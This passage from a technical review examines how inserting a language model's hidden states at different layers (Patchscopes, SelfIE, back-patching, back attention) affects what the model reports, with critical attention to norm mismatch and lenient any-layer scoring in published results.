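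How late a state is inserted also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced single tokens' hidden states with an average state, one layer at a time, to find out up to which layer the answer depended on them. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing states in the second half had little effect. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but replacements in the second half again had little effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, they skipped layers only for the earlier tokens in a text. Skipping layers in the second half barely affected the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. A state inserted after the middle may therefore arrive when other tokens' computations have mostly stopped using information from that position. This would hurt long descriptions more than a one-token answer produced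 at the placeholder itself.

Oversized states occur in ordinary forward passes, where the first token often acquires massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds these activations and that of the 31st layer, the second to last, cancels them. The blocks in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates, so the activations persist. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found much the same in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's state kept a stable norm and a similar pattern of values through the middle layers.

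Shi and colleagues argue that this rigidity makes attention less responsive to the text. They reduced it by masking some of the coordinates that attention reads, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved on five benchmarks without further training. The gains were all under one percentage point, so the rigidity apparently does little harm. But the model learned to work with this particular state during training, which it could not do with a transplanted one.

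A few large coordinates can also obscure the rest of a state, as happens at the first token. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, the states of different affected tokens have cosine similarities close to 1. After normalization, almost nothing remains except the shared pattern of large values. Transplanting such a state would insert nearly the same vector regardless of the source text, and rescaling would not restore the differences.

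### Does relative size predict influence?

If a contribution matters less as its share of the residual stream shrinks, as assumed so far, a model should work without detailed information from many layers back. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number of recent layers whose outputs each block must receive for the model to perform about as well as usual.

The GitHub user UFO-101 (2024) published code that tests GPT-2 XL for such a horizon on 100 passages of up to 100 tokens. Each block and the final readout receive the true outputs of only the most recent layers. The code replaces older outputs with their averages over the passages instead of deleting them. This preserves the average offset, so the test mainly measures the loss of information specific to each text.

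The model's loss fell from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons toward its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon grew, with the steepest drop between 10 and 25 layers. Under the worked example's assumptions, everything written more than 10 layers earlier makes up 41% of the stream's squared length, and everything written more than 25 layers earlier makes up 11%. The loss therefore approaches normal at about the horizon where the missing part becomes small.

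This is weaker support than it looks. A horizon of 25 has no effect on the first 25 layers, because nothing they read is that old. As the horizon grows, fewer layers lose any input, so the loss would fall even if old contributions never faded. Enforcing the horizon only on layers after the 20th would reduce the problem for horizons up to 20, but it would not test the earlier layers. The 12-layer GPT-2 small seems too shallow to show a horizon.

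Csordás and colleagues tested individual pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B by removing the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input, without passing the change on to other layers, and measuring how much the later layer's own output changed. Few pairs interacted strongly, and some of those were far apart. A layer can evidently depend on a small component of the stream if its weights pick out that component's direction. Relative size may predict influence reasonably well on average, but a particular later layer could still read a shrunken update or a nearly overwritten state.

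### When layers respond unusually

The derivation's weakest assumption is that layers produce updates of the usual size when given a misplaced state. Normalization ensures that the input has a typical length, but its direction may still be unusual for the layer receiving it.

Heimersheim and Turner's tests with random vectors show how much this can matter. When they applied the attention heads' combined matrices to a normalized random vector and summed the results, the total was about five times as long as a real attention output. Random inputs also activated about four times as many feed-forward neurons as real hidden states did. If a layer-40 state inserted at layer 5 received updates five times larger than usual, they would cancel out its norm ratio of 4.7, and the first layer would turn it by about 18 degrees instead of 4. The real effect is probably smaller, because a transplanted state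 is much more like a normal input than a random vector is, but the algebra doesn't determine how much smaller.

Some directions produce far larger responses. Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations in Llama 2 7B amplify one direction, with an output that grows with the square of the input's component along it. Ordinary tokens have almost no component in that direction. A state from another layer might have one, and a single block's output could then be much larger than even an oversized state. The norm ratio can't predict this, because two states with the same norm can produce very different responses.

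The angles also don't measure whether a turn is useful. An ordinary state and a misplaced one might both turn by 17 degrees at their first layer, the ordinary one because the layer added a relevant fact and the misplaced one because the layer processed its input incorrectly. The derivation predicts how strongly a state resists change, but whether the model can describe the state correctly depends on what the layers add to it.

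## Sweeps over source and target layers in untrained models

The algebra predicts how strongly a misplaced state resists change, but we need experiments to find out whether the model then describes the state correctly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, on models with no training for the task. They inserted states at the same layer the states were taken from, tried every pairing of source and target layers within one model, and moved states from a smaller model into a larger one.

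### Next-token prediction with matched layers

The matched-layer experiment tested how early a hidden state determines the model's next token. The researchers cut 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, at random points and saved the last token's hidden state after each layer. They inserted each state at the same layer while the model processed a prompt of repeated tokens, like the one in the "CEO" example, and recorded the most likely next token. Their main score, precision@1, is the share of passages for which this token matches the model's prediction for the original text.

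From layer 10 onward, the transplant beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did worse in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead and the other two were about level.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected poor results from the early layers, because those layers are still gathering context. The inspection prompt may also contribute. An early state at "Eiffel" probably represents little more than that word, so a prompt that invites repetition would produce "Eiffel", which counts as an error if the model's real prediction was "Tower". Norm mismatch is an unlikely cause, since the norm ratio stays close to 1 when the source and target layers match.

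The transplant has an advantage over both lenses that is unrelated to layer matching, because a state inserted at layer 20 of a 40-layer model still passes through 20 layers that the lenses skip. The tuned lens was also weaker than it could have been because its regression used only 10,000 examples. A state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 entries, so the regression had about two examples for each coefficient it fit per output. The original tuned lens instead trains its maps to match the model's final token probabilities.

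The experiment therefore shows that a state from layer 10 or later often determines the next token without its original context, provided the remaining layers can process it. This prompt was tested only with the same source and target layer, so the experiment doesn't show that matched layers work better than mismatched ones. Five random sets of repeated tokens gave similar results on Llama 2, especially in the upper layers, but a prompt with a single token after padding did worse overall.

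### Every pair of layers in GPT-J

The attribute-extraction experiment varied the source and target layers independently. The researchers took the state at the last token of a subject, such as "States" in "United States", from Wikipedia passages. They inserted it at the "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether the answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. The test covered 12 kinds of attribute and 1,453 examples, all of which GPT-J could complete correctly from an ordinary prompt.

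Success was highest when both layers were early to middle ones. It was lower for late source layers and for late target layers. (A separate test on multi-hop questions also favored early-to-middle target layers.) The researchers left the length of the states unchanged, so many of these pairings also had a norm mismatch. If GPT-J's norms grow with depth, as they do in most of the models measured, the four regions of the grid compare as follows:

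| Source layer | Target layer | Success | Likely norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to middle | Early to middle | Highest | Fairly close to 1 |
| Late | Early to middle | Lower | Above 1 |
| Early to middle | Late | Lower | Below 1 |
| Late | Late | Lower | Fairly close to 1 |

In the last row, late states did poorly even in late layers, where their norm was roughly right, so a norm mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Separating the effects of norm and layer in the second and third rows would require rescaling the states.

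Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that late source layers work less well because language models learn to predict the next token, so late states increasingly represent that token rather than the subject's attributes. They cite earlier work that used a linear map to extract attributes and found no decline in late layers when the attribute was the next token. They suggest that the attribute may still be in the state but harder to extract, and that a more expressive mapping function might recover it.

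They attribute the trouble with late targets to placeholder contamination, but contamination can't affect the first token of the answer. Late targets also leave few layers in which to look up a fact such as a country's largest city, which would harm the first token as well as later ones. Scoring only the first token would help to separate these two explanations, which the 20-token score combines.

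### Placeholder contamination

Prompts that ask for a description give the clearest evidence of contamination. Vicuna 13B began describing the placeholder instead of Paris Hilton at layer 7, and its description of Dwayne Johnson failed at the same layer. Its description of James Bond did not fail until layer 10, where the model described a variable "representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", apparently mixing the inserted state with the placeholder. Its description of Queen Victoria was still correct at layer 10, and none of the published examples from Pythia 12B described a placeholder. Contamination therefore has no fixed starting layer, even within one model.

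These tests used the same layer as source and target, which makes the trend hard to interpret. A later source state has passed through more layers that can combine the words of a name. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", for instance, Vicuna described a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. But a later target layer also leaves the placeholder's original states in place at more layers. Across 400 names, the overlap between Vicuna's descriptions and Wikipedia's rose through the first five layers and then slowly fell, as expected if these two effects compete. None of the tests used a different placeholder or blocked attention to its early states.

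Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with the same source and target layer, and choosing an earlier target for open-ended descriptions. They found late target layers less useful in general. They also recommend putting the placeholder late in the inspection prompt, which probably helps because fewer prompt tokens can attend to it before the answer begins. They say these simple heuristics worked in their experiments, but that more complicated prompts may require testing many configurations.

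### One correct answer from many attempts

The attribute experiment mainly compared the transplant with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the hidden state. The transplant did significantly better on six of the 12 attributes. For a company's chief executive, it was correct in 47.8% of cases, against 5.0% for the probe. But the researchers counted the transplant as correct if any target layer produced the answer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the transplant had 28 attempts for every source layer, compared with one for the probe.

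Counting a success when any of 28 attempts succeeds can raise accuracy a lot. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts share the same state and prompt, so the gain is smaller, but its size is unknown. The scoring rule affects the comparison with the probe, but not the grid of layer pairs, where each cell reports a single pairing. The significance test treats each layer's accuracy as a separate observation, although neighboring layers hold similar states, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

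Li and colleagues repeated the attribute experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used source layers 1 to 15 because including all layers had lowered the average in early tests. They also reported one fixed pairing, from layer 15 into the first layer. For comparison, they trained T5-Base to reconstruct the source text from a single layer-15 state, then had Llama answer the question from that reconstruction.

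| Attribute | Any target layer correct | Layer 15 into the first layer | Answer from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31% | 11% | 44% |
| Food and country | 21% | 9% | 25% |
| Athlete's position | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Athlete's sport | 73% | 16% | 49% |
| Product's company | 32% | 7% | 39% |
| Star's constellation | 28% | 6% | 5% |

The drop between the first two columns depends partly on scoring and partly on how well this pairing, from a middle layer into the first, works compared with the others. The last column shows that a transplant can fail even when the layer-15 state contains the information about the source text. For five of the six attributes, another decoder did much better from that state than the transplant into the first layer did, though that decoder had been trained on 8.8 million passages.

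A test with shuffled facts gives more direct evidence that some answers are right by chance. Li and colleagues trained a source model on invented people with shuffled attributes, so that names no longer hinted at the answers. They then used a model without this training to describe the source model's hidden states. Patchscopes still scored 24% on favorite sports and 27% on favorite board games, while a trained method with a single attempt scored 8% and 1%. The researchers think there are so few common sports and games that one of Patchscopes' many outputs often names the right one by chance.

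The scores also vary between runs. The any-layer average rose from 38% to 49% when the jobs ran one after another instead of in parallel. The paper also gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same fixed pairing, with the athlete's sport at 16% in one and 22% in the other. Small differences between neighboring cells of a layer grid therefore deserve little weight unless they recur across runs.

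### Fitted maps between models

The cross-model experiment partly separates the effect of layer choice from that of vector length, because it uses a map that corrects both length and direction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the next-token test with a smaller model as the source and a larger one from the same family as the target. For each pair of layers, they fitted an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from the smaller model's states to approximations of the larger model's states at the target layer.

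Precision reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. It was highest when the source and target layer numbers matched and when the target layer was early. Since the map should give each state about the right length and average for its new layer, the differences in precision between layer pairs must have other causes. A linear map may translate poorly between distant layers, and an early target leaves more layers of the larger model to process the transplanted state. These results are good evidence that the choice of layer matters even after a correction, at least for next-token prediction.

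The evidence is weaker for models from different families. Li and colleagues fitted a map from Llama-3.1-8B to Ministral-8B and used it to insert Llama's layer-15 states into Ministral's first layer. Accuracy on the six attributes averaged about 8%, compared with 12% when Llama described its own states at the same pair of layers. Both figures are too low to show whether changing families reduced accuracy further.

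### Translation prompts in Llama 2

Same-layer transplants can also show at which layer a state acquires a particular piece of information. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, used pairs of translation prompts with different words and languages. The source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last token's state from the source prompt to the same layer and position in the second, and measured the probability of each word in each language over 200 pairs of prompts.

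In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the results fell into three ranges:

- At layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 16 onward, it answered "book" in Italian.

The transplanted state evidently encoded the output language before it encoded the word. In the first range, the inserted state came from the correct layer and had about the right norm, but it had no visible effect because it contained nothing specific to the translation. Later layers rebuilt the answer from the rest of the second prompt. A researcher who saw only the fluent, sensible answer could easily have mistaken this for a successful transplant.

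The researchers next replaced the states of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer up to the last one, and found that the useful range was almost the opposite. The model answered "book" in Chinese when the replacement began anywhere from layer 0 to 15, and "lemon" when it began later. By layer 16, information about the word had already reached the last token. The best layer for a transplant in this model therefore depends on the position and on when information moves from it to other tokens.

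When the replacement in this experiment began at layer 15, the word's states in layers 0 to 14 still represented "lemon", but the model translated "book". Placeholder contamination from untouched early states evidently does little harm if later tokens attend to the position mainly in higher layers. However, the task required only a short answer, and the replacement covered every remaining layer, which is more than a normal transplant does.

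Dumas and colleagues then replaced the word's states with an average over prompts in several languages, and the probability of the correct translation went up. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than their average length, so some loss of length was harmless here. They found the same overall behavior in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B.

### Transplanting states from written reasoning

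In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran a much larger same-layer sweep on grade-school math problems. They asked the model to reason step by step in the source prompt and to give only the answer in the second prompt. They took the state of each token in the written reasoning, inserted it at the last token of the second prompt, and checked the final answer. They tested every second layer plus the last one.

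In Llama 3.1 8B, transplants led to a correct answer an average of 19.6% of the time at early layers, 31.4% at middle layers and 30.0% at late layers. The best single layer was 17, at 32.7%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding averages were 24.9%, 27.9% and 33.8%, and the best layer was the last one, at 35.3%. Without a transplant, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly and Qwen answered 19.8%.

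The paper also reports that at least one transplant succeeded for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. These figures have the same weakness as the any-target-layer score, but even more so, because each problem allowed an attempt for every tested layer and every token of the reasoning. The per-transplant rates of roughly 20% to 35% better indicate how often a single attempt works.

Even those rates probably overstate how much of the solution is in the state. In a control, random vectors of the same norm replaced the states behind successful transplants, and 20.7% of the answers were still correct. Apparently, disturbing the prompt's last state is sometimes enough to make the model work through the problem instead of answering directly.

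Qwen's peak at the last layer supports this reading. Later tokens cannot attend to the last layer's output, which only determines the scores for the next token. A transplant there can therefore affect the answer only by changing its first token. If that alone produces the highest success rate, the inserted state may only need to make the model begin a worked solution, and need not contain the solution itself.

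Two other results are consistent with this. States from verbs led to correct answers more often than states from the numbers used in the arithmetic (41.8% against 13.2% in Llama), and Mehrafarin and colleagues found that verbs and names were more likely to trigger full written reasoning. States from the first quarter of the reasoning also did better than those from the last quarter, even though more of the problem has been solved by then. The researchers instead conclude that useful information is concentrated in the early tokens.

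A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), keeps the same-layer method but uses only three late layers per model (27, 29 and 31 in Llama; 23, 25 and 27 in Qwen) to limit computation. This leaves out layer 17, Llama's best layer in the earlier sweep, though the late layers had scored almost as well on average.

### A sweep on Qwen3-4B

Tuning the layer does not guarantee a useful description. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, used a training-free baseline for turning a vector back into text. They averaged the hidden states of a scientific abstract at one layer of Qwen3-4B and inserted the average into placeholder slots in a second prompt. They swept over layers, slot counts and decoding styles, and chose layer 15 with eight slots.

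The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model produced text describing the document as empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract and let the model continue produced text with some information about the topic, but this text could be matched to its source among 99 other abstracts from the same subfield only 6.0% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The paper's own method, which uses a trained network to turn each document into a small update of the model's weights, reached 91.8%. Of 500 texts decoded from hidden states, 100 became repetitive, compared with one for the trained method.

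The baseline did better when it only had to name a field of physics from the average of many papers. Its labels scored 0.476 for overlap with the official names, compared with 0.575 for the trained method. The transplant apparently preserved broad topics much better than details.

Averaging may have contributed to the poor result as much as the choice of layer did. If the average included the first token, whose massive activations can give its state a far larger norm than the others, that state could have dominated the average and made different abstracts look alike. An average over a whole abstract is also an unusual input for any layer. The result is therefore weak evidence against transplanting single states, but it shows that a search over layers can end with a poor decoder.

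### When the answer follows the model's expectations

In their purple broccoli experiment, Gong and colleagues patched at matched layers, but did not choose them by trying each one and comparing the answers. A better layer might therefore have made the model rely on the inserted state. Testing a full grid of layers takes a lot of compute. The reproduction by Li and colleagues required 2,880 combinations of source layer, target layer and attribute, and about 102 GPU-hours per model.

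Instead, they gave each layer a score with two parts. The first, weighted 0.8, used the logit lens to measure how strongly the layer favored the color in the text over the typical one. The second, weighted 0.2, measured the similarity between the direction that would most increase the correct answer's probability and the direction a trained probe associated with that color. The table gives the share of correct answers at the chosen layers, for objects whose typical color the model clearly preferred.

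| Model | Chosen layer | Plain transplant | With recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 of 32 | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 of 16 | 39% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 of 32 | 23% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 of 36 | 48% | 73% |

The prompt offered two colors, so random guessing would be right half the time. All four models did worse than that with a plain transplant, which suggests that their expectations biased them toward the wrong answer. When the prompt gave examples and left the answer open, accuracy fell to between 5% and 18%.

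The recalibration corrects for these expectations by subtracting the scores that the ordinary word "broccoli" produces:

recalibrated score = (1 + α) · score with the inserted state − α · score with the ordinary word

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The gains suggest that the inserted states carried the unusual color. However, the correct answer in this test was always the less typical color, so a method that penalizes the typical one might gain accuracy without reading the color from the state. Adding cases where the source text calls the broccoli green would help check this.

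Changing the layer is largely untested as a remedy. Adjusting the weights in the score moved the selected layer among only two or three candidates per model, and the researchers did not report color accuracy across all layers. The problem occurred at depths from 41% to 69%, though in different models. The shuffled-facts test by Li and colleagues is also discouraging. When the describing model received states from a model that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, because the originals fit the associations it already had with the names.

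## Putting late hidden states into early layers

One of the first methods for making a model describe its own hidden states inserts every state near the bottom of the model, and several later experiments have moved late states into early layers with some success. Late states should fit badly there, because their norms are usually too large and they already contain updates that the next layers will add again. GPT-J also answered attribute questions poorly when the states came from late source layers.

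### SelfIE inserts every state at layer 3

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, work mainly with Llama 2 70B Chat, which has 80 layers. Their inspection prompt puts five placeholder tokens in the user's message and starts the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrite all five placeholders at layer 3 with the same hidden state, whichever layer it came from, without rescaling it. The model then completes the reply.

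They tested this on passages from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each passage describes a series of actions that leaves an object in a particular condition. They took the hidden state at the object's last mention and asked the model to choose between the true condition and a false one. Across 3,400 passages, accuracy ranged from 60% to 80% and rose with the source layer. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

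Random guessing between the two options would be right about half the time, so the lower end of this range is not impressive. A later state should be a worse match for layer 3, but it has also passed through more layers that could gather information from the passage. The rise therefore shows only that the added information outweighed any loss from the worse fit. This test was also easier than the attribute test on GPT-J, where the model had to produce the answer without seeing any options.

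When Chen and colleagues varied the target layer, layers below 20 generally gave higher accuracy. They suggest that a state inserted too late can't reach the output in the remaining layers. Early insertion also reduces placeholder contamination.

SelfIE includes a partial check on faithfulness. If a state represents only Mount Everest, the model may still add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of a description:

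relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, inserted state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A high score means the word depends on the inserted state, but not that the word is correct. A low score is harder to interpret because the text the model has already written can also make a word more likely. After "Mount Everest", for example, "tourist" would score low even if the state did contain that idea.

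### Do all layers share a representation?

Chen and colleagues justify using a fixed target layer by appealing to the residual stream. The model scores the next token by applying one matrix to the sum of all the layers' outputs. They hypothesize that the layers therefore share a representation, so a state from one layer should be readable at another.

John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that the residual stream's additive structure guarantees very little. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer q, every later block receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly, so the outputs those blocks add to the stream change too. The state at a later layer therefore need not change by v, or by a simple function of v. Hewitt also notes that even in a network without residual connections, the last state is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs,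 with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others.

He accepts that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which additive interventions work. But this has to be established by experiment, not inferred from the architecture. SelfIE's argument has another gap, because the final matrix reads the whole sum only at the top of the model. Layer 4 never receives layer 60's output during training, so nothing forces it to learn to read the directions layer 60 writes to.

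Experiments on reordering layers partly support the idea of a shared representation. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that models tolerated skipping or switching middle layers, but that skipping early layers was catastrophic. This suggests that the beginning, middle and end of a model use separate representations. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found similar boundaries in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, at layers 6 and 25. Running layers 18 to 22 twice, with no training, improved accuracy on a set of exam questions. This is late-to-early patching over a short distance, since layer 22's output goes back into layer 18. But accuracy collapsed when the repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6.

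Layers with similar hidden states aren't necessarily interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026) points out that they can still compute different functions.

If Llama 2 70B has a boundary at about the same relative depth as Qwen3-8B, it would be near layer 13, which would make SelfIE's layer 3 too early. The norm mismatch may explain why SelfIE works anyway. Early layers can barely change the direction of an oversized state, so it might pass almost unchanged to middle layers that can use it. If so, scaling the state down to the normal norm for layer 3 would make the descriptions worse. SelfIE also changes only the placeholders, so the early layers can still process the rest of the prompt normally, whereas repeating a block affects every token.

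### Back-patching failed questions

A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to repair such failures by back-patching, which is late-to-early patching within a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the question and save one token's hidden state at a source layer.
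2. Run the same question again and put the saved state at the same token, but at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

The state passes through some of the layers a second time. The researchers used questions for which the model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong. They removed questions the model could answer without the entity or the first relation, since these didn't require two steps. They patched either the last token of the entity ("Imagine") or the last token of the prompt ("is"), and counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers led to the right answer.

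| Model | Failed questions | Layer pairs available | Rescued at the entity | Rescued at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The third column follows from the number of layers L, which allows L(L−1)/2 pairs with the target before the source.

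In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at the entity mostly moved a state from a lower layer to an even lower one, and late target layers never worked. Successful patches at the last token mostly moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. Only the last-token results show that a state can be useful after being moved back many layers.

### Counting the best of many layer pairs

The rescue rates have the same weakness as the any-target-layer scores for GPT-J, because they count a question as rescued if any attempt succeeds. Here each question gets at least 496 attempts instead of 28. A random error rarely produces the right name, so luck probably doesn't explain all the rescues. But the percentages don't measure how often a typical patch works. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions without a way to choose the layers in advance.

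They also report that accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the model already answered correctly. This is easy to achieve under the same scoring rule, because a question counts as correct if one pair of source and target layers preserves the answer, even if every other pair made the answer wrong.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) found that choosing the best source and target layers for each question gave a gain of over 30% on Gemma 2 9B, but no single pair of layers matched that across all questions. Moving late hidden states into the earliest layers regularly made the results worse.

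The multi-hop experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues has the same scoring problem on a smaller set of questions. They split a question such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" into two parts. They ran the model on just "the company that created Visual Basic Script", then inserted the last token's state at the end of "The current CEO of", hoping it would stand in for "Microsoft".

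The experiment used Vicuna 13B and 46 questions for which the model knew both facts. The model's accuracy was 50% with the transplant, 20% with the ordinary question, and 36% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. But a question counted as correct for the transplant if any of 1,600 layer pairs worked, while each baseline had one attempt. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer. Its reported score of 35.71% is impossible with 46 questions, so it was probably calculated from a different number.

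In the layer-by-layer results, target layers 6 to 16 worked best for states from most source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later targets fail because the model has already processed "CEO of" and copied the result elsewhere, so the company is inserted too late to affect the answer.

Pairs with a target no later than the source also did better on average, but this could happen even if moving a state backward doesn't help. If targets 6 to 16 were best and the source layer made no difference, about 75% of the pairs in that band would still have a target no later than the source, because most of the model's 40 layers come after layer 16.

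Other experiments found limits to late-to-early patching. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied two audio language models that sometimes failed to recall sounds from earlier in a conversation. The researchers took the last token's state from a successful run, at the layer where a probe could read the sound best, and inserted it into a failed run. Inserting it at the same layer or up to four layers later worked well. Inserting it eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

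The paper concludes that the sound information is concentrated in middle and upper layers, but the inserted state came from the same layer each time, so it contained that information even when the patch failed. The earlier layers may have been unable to use it, or the layers after them may have overwritten it with information from the failed run.

Repeating back-patching doesn't help. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched image tokens in vision-language models up to ten times, using the layers that had worked best for a single patch. For all but one combination of task and model, accuracy kept falling after the first round. The researchers think that each round moves the states further from anything the layers encountered in training.

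### Why might an earlier layer help?

Biran and colleagues argue that the model sometimes identifies the bridging entity, such as John Lennon, too late. By the time this information reaches the last token, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about Lennon's spouse. Back-patching returns the hidden state to earlier layers that contain the fact, or at least gives the model more layers to finish the computation.

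Their measurements partly support this. They used Patchscopes to find the average layer at which a bridging entity, such as John Lennon, first became decodable. In Llama 3 8B, the average was 8.9 for questions the model got right and 11.9 for those it got wrong. The entity also appeared later on failed questions in three other models, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

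Lepori and colleagues describe a similar problem with ambiguous words. If a text mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, the model has to identify the bank as a riverbank before the question's tokens attend to "bank". The researchers removed attention to the clue in blocks of five layers, which reduced accuracy only in the first half of the model. Information added to "bank" after that point comes too late to affect the answer. Putting the later hidden state of "bank" into an earlier layer makes the correct meaning available in time.

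Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models resolve the facts in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridging entity at layer 5.6. Among questions where both could be decoded, the final answer came first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

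One hypothesis is that early layers recall many related facts at once, including facts needed for later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. On this account, the model fails a question when it recalls the later facts too weakly. Inserting a deep state into an early layer makes the model more likely to recall those facts and therefore to answer correctly.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Liu and colleagues didn't run any back-patching experiments. They also found no inversion in the average layers for two-step questions, the kind whose answers Biran and colleagues corrected with back-patching. Even for four-step questions in Llama 3, the gap between the final answer and the first bridging entity shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question. In GPT-J, the final answer to four-step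 questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridging entity at 5.4. Liu and colleagues also found that the inputs to GPT-J's feed-forward blocks were much less similar across layers than within a layer, so it is less clear how an early layer would use a deep state to recall more facts.

Back-patching may also rescue a failed question without extra recall. In 33% to 65% of the failed questions, depending on the model, Biran and colleagues could already decode the correct final answer from the last token. Back-patching that token might only strengthen an answer that the model had ranked below another candidate. Comparing rescue rates for questions with and without a decodable answer would help test this.

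Whatever the mechanism behind back-patching, correcting an answer is a different task from describing a hidden state. In back-patching, the original question is still in the prompt, and the state returns to the token it came from. The other tokens can supply missing information, and the patch may only need to change which answer the model ranks highest. To describe a state, the model has to recover its content in a prompt that doesn't otherwise contain it.

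In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues generated descriptions of hidden states from the entity token. States from early layers revealed the bridging entity at a range of target layers, but states from late layers revealed it almost only when the target was the final layer, which is roughly the logit lens. Moving those late states to early layers rarely produced the right description, although back-patching late states from the last token often rescued an answer. The two tests used different tokens, so they aren't directly comparable, but the results are a good reason not to use rescue rates as evidence for faithful descriptions.

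### Training early layers to read later ones

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, give another explanation for why models fail two-step questions. They used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", for which the correct answer is Leopold. On 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 52% of the time and named the bridging person (in this example, Maria) 42% of the time. When the last token attends to the late state at "mother", that state promotes "Maria" directly. The state also activates some knowledge about Maria's spouse in the last few layers, but too weakly to compete with "Maria".

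Yu and colleagues say that this partly agrees with the idea of hopping too late. Their remedy, back attention, gives an early layer access to later states through a small trained attention module. The model first runs normally and stores its hidden states. The module then forms queries from the early layer's states, and keys and values from the states at all higher layers and all available positions. It adds the result to the early layer's input, and the model runs again from there. In symbols,

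B = softmax(QKᵀ / √d′) V W

where Q comes from the early layer, K and V come from the higher ones, d′ is the length of a query or key vector, and W is a trained output matrix. The original model's weights stay frozen.

The choice of early layer mattered. On sums of three numbers, the first version of Llama 7B was correct 67.1% of the time without the module. Results fluctuated a lot with the module at layers 0 to 5, peaked at 93.2% at layer 6, and declined steadily at later layers. With the module at layer 6, accuracy on the two-step questions from *Hopping Too Late* also rose sharply:

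| Model | Without back attention | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

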